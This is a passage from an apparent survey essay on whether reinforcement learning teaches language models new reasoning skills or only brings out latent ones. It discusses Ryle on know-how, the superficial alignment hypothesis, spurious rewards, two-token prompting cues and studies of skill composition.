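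The wrong-answer result is the most informative one here because those solutions could not have taught Llama which answers were right, so their way of working must have helped. But the experiment does not show whether Llama learned a new step or only the habit of using one it already knew. It could already add, multiply and compare numbers, and backtracking in Countdown needs little more than giving up one combination and trying another. A defender of Venhoff and colleagues' view can say that fine-tuning brought out an ability Llama already had, while an opponent can say that Llama could do the arithmetic but not the search.

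Either way, RL by itself did not supply the behaviours in 250 steps. Gandhi and colleagues go further and say that RL can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful answers, but this claim overlooks the effects of shared parameters. The evidence also comes mainly from small models on one game, where trying combinations and checking totals is most of the task. Counting behaviours in text can also miss some of them, because late in training Qwen stopped writing out its checks in words and just tried one combination after another.

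### Ryle's stupid player

Philosophers have long disputed what it means to know how to do something. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how amounts to knowing facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, his best-known objection is a regress. If acting intelligently required first considering a fact, and people can consider facts intelligently or stupidly, then considering that fact intelligently would require first considering another, and so on without end. Ryle also held that telling a stupid player facts, however many, would not by itself make him clever. He thought of know-how as an ability. Navarro (2019) describes know-how in this tradition as including success "in the relevant circumstances".

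Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) revived intellectualism. On their account, someone knows how to do something if she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. The regress then stops because people can use a fact without deliberately thinking about it, as a driver does when braking at a red light. But someone watching from the poolside may know "that is a way to swim" and still drown if thrown in. Intellectualists usually answer that a swimmer represents the method in a practical form. Carlotta Pavese compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that a system can already execute and specifies how to combine them.

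A newer version of the regress argument is about knowing when to apply what one knows. Someone may know many sound maxims and still apply the wrong one to her situation. People can choose a maxim well or badly, so choosing well seems to require know-how. If that know-how is just more knowledge of facts, she has to apply those facts well too. Intellectualists reply that a good choice can be evidence of know-how even if no further know-how guided it.

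Ryle's clever player has more than a list of moves, and Pavese's program includes how the operations fit together. Others, such as Ellen Fridland, make the point explicitly. Fridland counts strategic control as part of skill, alongside attention and control of movement. By strategic control she means, roughly, the use of goals and plans to guide a performance.

If someone can perform every move but never picks the right one, whether they have the skill depends on how much judgement the choice requires. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess can make any move that a grandmaster makes, but clearly lacks the skill, because each position calls for a new decision. Nobody would say that ten years of training merely triggered the beginner's latent mastery. A competent driver who forgets to check her blind spot when reversing needs only a reminder, because one rule covers every case, and it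 would be odd to say that the reminder taught her to drive.

### A trigger or the core of problem solving

Some reasoning steps, such as "check the answer before giving it", are like the blind spot example, and a model could learn them as habits or perhaps pick them up from a few opening words. Others, such as "this approach is failing, so try induction", are more like chess. Solving a hard problem may mostly consist of deciding which known step that particular problem needs next. In the earlier example of thirteen two-way branches, a model might be able to write each step and still almost never finish the solution.

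People can agree that "RLVR teaches models when" and still disagree about whether this is a new capability. If deciding when to use a skill is a simple trigger, crude timing should work nearly as well as the reasoning model's timing. The large effect of the general vector and the success of wrong solutions in Countdown both suggest this. If deciding when is the core of the skill, timing should help only when it fits the particular problem, and it should help more as problems get harder. Matched steps add 6.6 points over random ones, which is some evidence for this second view.

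A variant of the hybrid could separate the two readings. Researchers could replace the reasoning model's signal with a fixed schedule, such as a plan at the start and a check after each result, or with the sequence of steps recorded on a different problem. If the hybrid still closed most of the gap, "trigger" would be the better word. If it did no better than random choice, training would have taught something much closer to what chess players learn. Researchers could also train the classifier to recognise the right moments from the base model's activations alone. Success on new problems would show that the base model already had the information needed for good timing, although the model would still have had to learn to act on it.

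## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the size of the intervention

Many arguments that a base model already had a capability rest on how little intervention it took to elicit it. Venhoff and colleagues reasoned this way when they steered a base model on about a tenth of its tokens, using a reasoning model to determine when to steer. This inference predates RLVR and comes from research on turning base models into chat assistants, where a little fine-tuning greatly changed a model's behaviour.

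### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, here meaning training a model to act as an assistant, only teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, they argued, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

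"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, or about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 750 of these examples from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from a collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

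Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an assistant model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed most on words such as "However" and "Thank", and on safety disclaimers.

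These percentages can make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. At 77.7% agreement, a 200-token answer contains about 45 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, and each of them can change everything after it. The test also has the base model predict each token from the tuned model's preceding text, so it never has to continue from its own choices.

Their second experiment avoids the problem because the base model writes the whole answer. The prompt, called URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long and contains general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt, compared with 4.47 for its assistant version. Lin and colleagues add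 that mathematics and coding may still need training.

### What the raters missed

Both studies date from 2023 and relied mainly on judgements of chat answers, which can be a poor measure of capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of prompts. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, and sometimes did worse. One answer about reinforcement learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was wrong throughout.

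This undermines the evidence in *LIMA* more than the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis roughly predicts that broad fine-tuning will copy a style without changing what the model knows. But Gudibande and colleagues found an exception when they trained only on about 6,000 examples of ChatGPT answering one kind of factual question. Accuracy on such questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with objective answers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The first copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the second 46.5%. GPT-4o, used as a preference judge, chose the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%.

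Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number increased, and accuracy grew as a power law in the number of examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that training on 7,500 worked solutions may only make a model more reliable at using a method it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". The hypothesis as first stated does not settle the question, because it does not specify how high a model should score after a small amount of training.

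### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, fill this gap by measuring an intervention in bits. A task $T$ consists of inputs, their probabilities and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

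$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same minimum for programs that can also use a model's weights $\theta$ free of charge. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without the pretrained model and only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for "short", because they see no principled place to put one.

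No algorithm can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the shortest length. The candidate programs are of three kinds, each matching an older argument for the hypothesis. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and some contain a small set of extra weights. Standard Python libraries don't count toward a program's length.

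On GSM8K, the unadapted base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the program has only 3.3 bits per problem, far too few to encode the answers. A program of roughly 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

The score for SmolLM3, a smaller model, kept rising until programs reached about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up nearly the same space, so a program of that length could replace the whole model. After post-training, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits added little for any model tested. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. They caution that the post-training data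 included GSM8K's training problems. SmolLM3's best score under any program also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%. A shorter program length alone does not explain that rise, unless the base model could have scored higher with a program that nobody found.

Because the definition includes $\delta$, adaptation can be superficial at 72% and far from superficial at 95%, which answers Raghavendra and colleagues. Including $\delta$ also answers *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted improvements as superficial only if retraining a model's output layer could achieve them, and found that reasoning tasks needed more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict the term to that layer, and their other methods gave shorter programs with higher scores on GSM8K.

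However, the measure counts the finished program and not the search that found it, which here drew on a large set of worked solutions. It also puts no limit on how long the program may run.

### Rewards from a coin toss

The same inference has been applied to reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The first version of the abstract also reports a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the natural conclusion is that the model could already do most of what it appeared to learn.

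Random rewards can still move a model in a consistent direction. GRPO uses clipping, which stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio, commonly 20% either way. A token that starts at 1% stops rising at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but this uneven limit makes the model drift towards outputs that were already likely. The later conference abstract of *Spurious Rewards* gives this clipping bias as the explanation. In Qwen2.5-Math, the already likely behaviour was writing out reasoning as code.

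The effect depends heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining, and reports that on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices.

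Shao's team later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If an irrelevant prompt helps nearly as much as training with random rewards, the default prompt was probably a poor way to measure the model.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the data it was then trained on. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, during mid-training, a stage that uses more selective, task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. The table gives percentage accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems.

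| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Before | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the answers and rewards cannot fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues propose using such training to probe what they call reachability, the highest expected score a model can attain within stated limits on training.

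The best runs make the effect look more consistent than it is. In the second row, nearly all of the mean gain comes from the run that reached 80%, which gained 66.5 points. The other fifteen runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. The last row depends less on its best run, since the mean gain stays near 12 points without it.

### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) used a much smaller intervention in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest, without changing its weights. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, the tokens were "Alright" and a comma.

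With its cue, Olmo's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, while the version trained with RL directly from the base model scored 75%. Qwen's rose from 72% to 87%, about level with its RL-trained version. The answers also became longer, but the cue helped even when the researchers cut all answers to the same length. Some other openings also produced longer answers but lowered accuracy below what the model scored without a cue.

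The researchers searched for the cue using 30 training problems and no answer key. They started with the 20 two-token openings that the base model was most likely to write. For each opening, they sampled 16 continuations per problem and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is lower when more of the answers agree. They kept the opening with the lowest average entropy. For Olmo, this opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings they tested.

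RL seems to find the same openings. In Wang and colleagues' runs, 300 steps of GRPO raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same text, the trained and untrained models' predictions differed most at the first two positions and were largely the same afterwards. Supplying the cue had about the same effect as 100 steps of training for Olmo and 50 for Qwen.

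The cue alone does not explain all of Olmo's gain. If answers that begin with it are right 78% of the time, the others must be right about 36% of the time to give the base model's 42%. Raising the share of answers that begin with the cue to 65% would then lift accuracy only to about 63%. Other good openings probably account for much of the remaining gain, because the base model reached RL-level accuracy when it continued from openings the trained model had written.

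Wang and colleagues traced the cue to Olmo's mid-training data, in which "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated mid-training on the edited sample. When answers opened with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. The word's meaning evidently doesn't matter, and the text that follows it must come from what the model had already learned.

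These results cover fairly short RL runs and problems that the base models often solve already. They show that RL can raise pass@1 mostly by changing how answers begin. They provide little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage training may add capabilities.

### When a small push adds something and a large one does not

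A short message can also teach a model something new. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and 49% when the prompt included a sentence describing the event. Adding the sentence raised the score of a version fine-tuned for multi-step questions from 32% to 86%. A sentence is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but these sentences supplied information that the weights could not have contained, such as who topped Spotify's chart in a year after the training data ended.

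Similarly, in mathematics, a one-line hint may contain the idea a model lacks, and the model may then seem to have been able to solve the problem all along. An intervention with a small number of bits can add only a little information, but that information can still be important.

The two-token cue is much better evidence than a hint because it is the same for every problem and contains no mathematics. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two tokens carry at most 33 bits. If an evaluator chose a different opening for each problem, the choice could encode the answer, since an AIME answer takes only about 10 bits.

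A large training run can elicit a capability the model already had. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, and rewarded the answers at random. After 500 steps, the best of 32 runs had raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, none of the 32 runs passed 23%. This was a sizeable intervention in terms of computation, but the run contained no problems and no correct answers to learn from. Picking the best run required an answer key, though a choice among 32 runs conveys only 5 bits of information.

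So description length is a better guide here than the amount of training, but it can also mislead. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned Go from the rules by playing against itself. The rules and the training code make a short program, but nobody would say that the random network could already play Go. The definition handles this case in principle, because Go then has low complexity even without a pretrained model. In practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that $C(T_\delta)$ is hard to estimate, and RLVR on automatically generated problems may resemble the AlphaZero case. It is therefore safest to infer a latent capability when the intervention is short and also needs little computation, as with the two tokens.

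Finding a cue may require knowing the correct answers. Wang and colleagues could use agreement among answers because the models' most common answer was usually right. On harder problems, where a model often gives the same wrong answer, the opening that produces the most agreement might be the one that makes the model most consistently wrong, and only someone with an answer key or a checker could tell.

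Failing to find a cue is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. In the "chicken" experiment, removing "okay" from the data cut the probability of the original opening from 0.15 to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but supplying that opening by hand still worked. A search limited to likely openings would have missed it. Wang and colleagues found no cue for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tried, which fits the poor results of random rewards on Llama models, but the model may still be capable of the reasoning when given an opening they did not try.

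## Whether combining known skills is a new capability

A cue such as Wang and colleagues' "Okay" only helps a model that can already assemble a whole solution. Some models can do each step of a task on its own but almost never complete a task that joins two steps. If reinforcement learning (RL) teaches such a model to join them, a defender of the sharpening view can say that the model already had the skills it needed, while a defender of the expansion view can reply that the ability to combine them is new.

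### Two arguments about composition

One reason to call a combination of known skills new is that we already do so for people. We say a child has learned something new when she learns long division, even though she could already multiply and subtract. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite the psychologist John R. Anderson's 1982 work, which they read as showing that people learn new skills by combining old ones and then internalising the result. They therefore define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing capabilities to solve problems the model could not solve before.

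Another reason is the number of possible combinations. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* uses 25 simple functions, which can be chained in 625 ways for two steps and about 244 million ways for six. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that the number of composite tasks grows exponentially, so no system could learn each one from scratch. A model that handles most of them must have learned something about combining functions as well as the 25 functions themselves.

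The opposing argument, that a model gains nothing by joining familiar steps, fails for the same reason as the appeal to strict support, because taken strictly it leaves nothing that could count as new. The argument rests on an analogy with computer programs, which are all composed of instructions the processor could already execute, so a new program gives the processor no new instruction. But every proof is likewise a sequence of small inferences, and every text is a sequence of tokens the model could already produce. Even a network with random weights does the same kinds of arithmetic as a trained one, so by this reasoning pretraining would teach nothing.

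A weaker version is more plausible. Someone who can compute $f$ and $g$ and understands what $f(g(x))$ means can compute $f(g(x))$ without learning anything else. On this version, training adds something only if the model lacked a way to combine the parts, which experiments can test. The answer also depends on what counts as a part. One of the 25 supposedly indivisible functions appends a string's reverse to the string, which combines two other operations on the same list.

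### Functions taught singly and tested together

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Yuan and colleagues used invented skills so that pretraining could not have supplied the combinations. Each skill is a function with a meaningless name that transforms strings of letters. For example, func_16 removes any letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

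First, the researchers taught single functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered 50,000 one-function problems ten times each, with the function's code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, except on problems the model always solved, and deleted the code from the prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 remaining examples, using rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. Without the code, the model had to recall what each function does from its name.

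They then divided the functions into two groups. They trained the model with RL on problems built from one group, using a reward that depended only on the final string, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. The model therefore knew every function in the tests but had never practised combining them.

RL on single functions raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on problems with two functions and near zero on those with three or more. After RL on two-function problems, accuracy was 64% on new two-function problems, almost 30% with three functions and about 15% with four. RFT on the same training problems reached only 15% with two functions and never more than 2.6% with three.

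The types of failure also changed. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers to three-function problems. Before the second stage, the model being trained ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread the structure in over 35%. After RL on two-function problems, it no longer ignored the nesting in any answer, and its most common failure was a mistake inside a single function.

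Yuan and colleagues also compared the models' pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the first-stage model caught up with the RL-trained model as the number of samples increased, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On problems with five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from about 4 points at one sample to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems can hide this growing lead.

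The first-stage model could already solve many two-function problems given enough samples, so RL had successes to reinforce. Training mostly made those successes more common, but it also brought into the model's effective support five-function problems that it had rarely solved within 1,024 samples.

#### What the string task leaves open

Each prompt gives the combination, so the model only has to carry it out, whereas in competition mathematics the hard part is usually finding the right combination.

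The first stage may also have caused some of the failure that RL fixed. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in pretraining, but the first stage then trained it on 116,000 examples that each contained exactly one function. This could have taught it to ignore nesting, in which case RL undid an effect of the first stage. One way to check would be to show the model the code for two nested functions before and after the first stage. If it succeeded before and failed after, the model would have had the ability to follow nesting from the start.

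The comparison with RFT does not rule out teaching composition through supervised learning. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), RFT gave the best results on combined tasks for one Qwen model when the single-skill examples used a format designed for joining them. The format of the examples may therefore matter as much as the choice between RFT and RL.

#### Transfer to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice at combining string functions would help on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. None of the models received RL on Countdown. The table gives approximate accuracy on puzzles with three numbers.

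| Taught basic Countdown skills | RL on string problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | One and two functions | Failed completely |
| Yes | None | 17% |
| Yes | One function | 20% |
| Yes | One and two functions | 35% |

With four numbers, the last model solved about 6% and the others almost none. The Countdown results are better evidence of a general ability than greater depth on the string task, because in Countdown the model has to find the combination itself. The third row also shows that RL on strings helps much less without combinations. Still, training on two functions might have taught a broader habit, such as continuing to the end of a problem, which could help in Countdown without being a skill of composition.

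### Why mastering the parts is not enough

*OMEGA* (2025) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mathematics. After RL on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation with tasks on data structures, such as inserting items into a search tree. Some models trained on single operations and others on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task, but training on single operations did little for sequences. The difference was greatest when a later step needed results from several earlier branches. In those cases,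 models trained on single operations executed each operation almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to near zero on larger tasks.

They explain the difference with an upper limit on the probability of failing a task of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations as they occur in training. For each situation that can arise in a correct solution, we add up its frequencies at the $T$ steps and divide the sum by its frequency in single-operation training. $C_T$ is the largest of these ratios, and it is at least $T$ if the model can reach every step without a mistake. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the best possible guarantee is a failure rate of at most 20%. If some situation is ten times more common at an average step of the full task than in training, $C_T$ is at least 200, so the bound on the failure rate is above 100%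 and therefore uninformative.

The bound explains why success on the parts guarantees so little about success on the combination, but it also suggests that the model may never have fully learned the parts. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on each function with strings of 3 to 10 letters. Because func_15 triples a string's length, the next function could receive a longer input than any in the first stage. Some of what the model learned in RL may therefore have been how to apply $f$ to unfamiliar inputs, which is different from learning to combine $f$ and $g$.

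### Qu's map of starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether RL creates capabilities has no answer until someone specifies what the starting model can do. Qu proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is effective support for complete correct solutions. Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. If $q_j$ is the success rate on step $j$, the coverage of a problem is

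$$c = \min_j q_j$$

The minimum is used because one unreliable step can block the whole solution. The two measurements give three regimes.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Appear in samples | Reliable | Ordinary RL, mainly raising pass@1 |
| Composition-limited | Rare or unseen | Reliable | RL if it meets some successes; otherwise examples of combinations, easier problems first, or intermediate rewards |
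| Acquisition-limited | Rare or unseen | At least one unreliable | More training on the missing step, before or alongside RL |

If a model solves whole problems but fails the separate steps, Qu recommends checking the measurements first. The model may be solving the problem another way, or the tests of single steps may be poor. The boundaries between regimes depend on thresholds, and Qu gives no principled way to choose them.

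#### Two operations on five digits

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds three to the first digit, wrapping around from 9 to 0, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each, and a program checked every intermediate string as well as the answer.

Qu taught three small models either F alone or both operations. Some copies also received 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All copies then received the same 150 GRPO updates, repeated with three random seeds. The table gives percentages on 150 held-out problems, with 64 samples per problem.

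| Model | Supervised training | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 100 combinations | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 300 combinations | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only, 300 combinations | 0.3 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 37.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
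| Gemma-3-1B | F and G, 100 combinations | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G, 300 combinations | 96.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | F only, 300 combinations | 0.1 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G, 100 combinations | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G, 300 combinations | 19.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F only, 300 combinations | 0.5 | 9.3 | 39.9 | 55.1 |

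Models taught only F, or F with 100 combinations, stayed at zero throughout.

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation perfectly, but none solved any held-out problems in 9,600 samples. RL then helped only Gemma. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. If it solved each of these only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 samples, which was apparently enough for RL to build on.

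Gemma's result can support either view. RL took it from no successes in 9,600 samples on the held-out problems to a success rate of about 48% per attempt, which looks like a new capability. But before RL, Gemma already had rare successes on the training problems that training could amplify. The result therefore doesn't show that RL can produce a combination of skills that never appears in a model's samples before training.

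The models taught only F, plus 300 combinations, are harder to describe as joining known skills. Before RL, they used G correctly in some complete solutions but got it right at most 1% of the time when asked for G alone, so they had begun to learn the combination without having G as a separate skill.

These models also illustrate Qu's main caveat, that primitive coverage has not been shown to predict anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. All three improved under RL despite failing G in isolation, whereas only one of the three models that had mastered both operations separately improved. In both groups, improvement depended on whether complete solutions appeared at all.

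Separate practice does seem to help at an earlier stage, before RL. After the same 300 combinations, models that had learned both operations solved 19% to 96% of problems per attempt, compared with less than 1% for models taught only F. But the models that had learned both had also received more training overall.

#### An apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result like Qu's two failures. In its experiment, models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. After supervised training that included two-part chains, RL improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When the supervised data contained no chains, RL did not improve performance, even though the models had the separate skills. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

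The conflict may be due to whether each model could earn rewards early in training. Yuan and colleagues started RL on two-function problems, which their model could already solve sometimes. *Select and Improve* started RL on chains of at least three parts, and a model with no practice at chaining may never have earned a reward on those. If so, starting with two-part chains might have worked in *Select and Improve* too.

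### Learning the joints as well as the parts

To know the parts of a solution, a model must also know which earlier results each step needs. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, distinguish skills, which transform an input, from routing mechanisms, which select the earlier results that each step receives. They used 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and added ten routing rules. For example, one rule passes only the first result to the third step, and another passes both the first and second.

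One theory is that supervised fine-tuning presents skills and routing to a model without separating them, because each worked solution follows a familiar pattern. On this theory, RL produces more varied attempts, and the rewards help the model learn which pieces it can reuse. In one experiment, all the models first learned from three-step worked solutions. Accuracy on unseen four-step problems was 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after RL on single modules and 42.6% after RL on three-step combinations.

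Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the RL data, and accuracy fell on combinations that used them. Training on the functions alone did not restore accuracy on deeper problems, but training on combinations that contained them largely did. Removing a routing rule had a similar effect. This suggests that models learn how particular pieces fit together, and that a general skill at composition does not transfer equally well to every piece.

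The theory guarantees success on a new combination only if training included a compatible example of every local connection the combination needs. Under this condition, RL can greatly expand the range of problems a model solves, though a defender of the sharpening view could still call the result a rearrangement of known skills.

### Testing for a general ability to compose

Success on problems with more steps is weak evidence of a general ability. A model can solve every nested string problem by working outwards from the innermost function, so nesting six functions only means repeating the same procedure more times. The same is true of *Composition-RL* (2026), which links mathematics problems so that the answer to one is used in the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%, and larger models improved too. These gains could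 come from learning to carry a number forward reliably.

Changing the structure of a problem is a better test. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, note that researchers often confuse composition with handling longer problems. They represented Countdown solutions as trees, in which $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ is balanced and $a+(b\times(c-d))$ leans to the right. RL-trained models solved puzzles that needed tree shapes absent from training, which suggests they were reusing parts. But the ability was only partly general, since the models learned shallow, balanced trees first and stayed weak on right-leaning ones, even at the same depth.

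Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested whether a learned combination can become a reusable part. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen. During RL, the model first got better at single replacements, then began to merge several into one valid step. RFT instead produced many invalid shortcuts. In a related test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B found compressed solutions within 16 samples after RL, though it had rarely found them in 1,024 samples before. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that training had never required, which is hard to explain as memorising one composite task.

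Qu's task is too small for this purpose. Two to four operations that include both F and G can occur in only 22 orders, so a model could learn each order separately. The table offers slight evidence of this. After 100 combinations and before RL, Gemma solved 63.3% of the problems at least once in 64 samples, and its average success rate on those was about 87%. It had apparently learned some combinations well and others hardly at all.

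If a model has learned to compose in general, its accuracy on an unseen combination should be predictable from its accuracy on the parts. Yuan and colleagues' model scored 64% on combinations of two functions. If errors were independent, that would mean 80% accuracy per function, and the model should have scored 51% with three functions and 41% with four. It scored below 30% and about 15%. Longer intermediate strings could account for the shortfall, so a fair test would measure accuracy on each function using the strings it receives in the combination, then multiply those rates. Researchers could also teach the model a new function after RL, using only single-function examples, and see whether it combines that function with the others as well as the same calculation predicts.

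## How finely a capability is described

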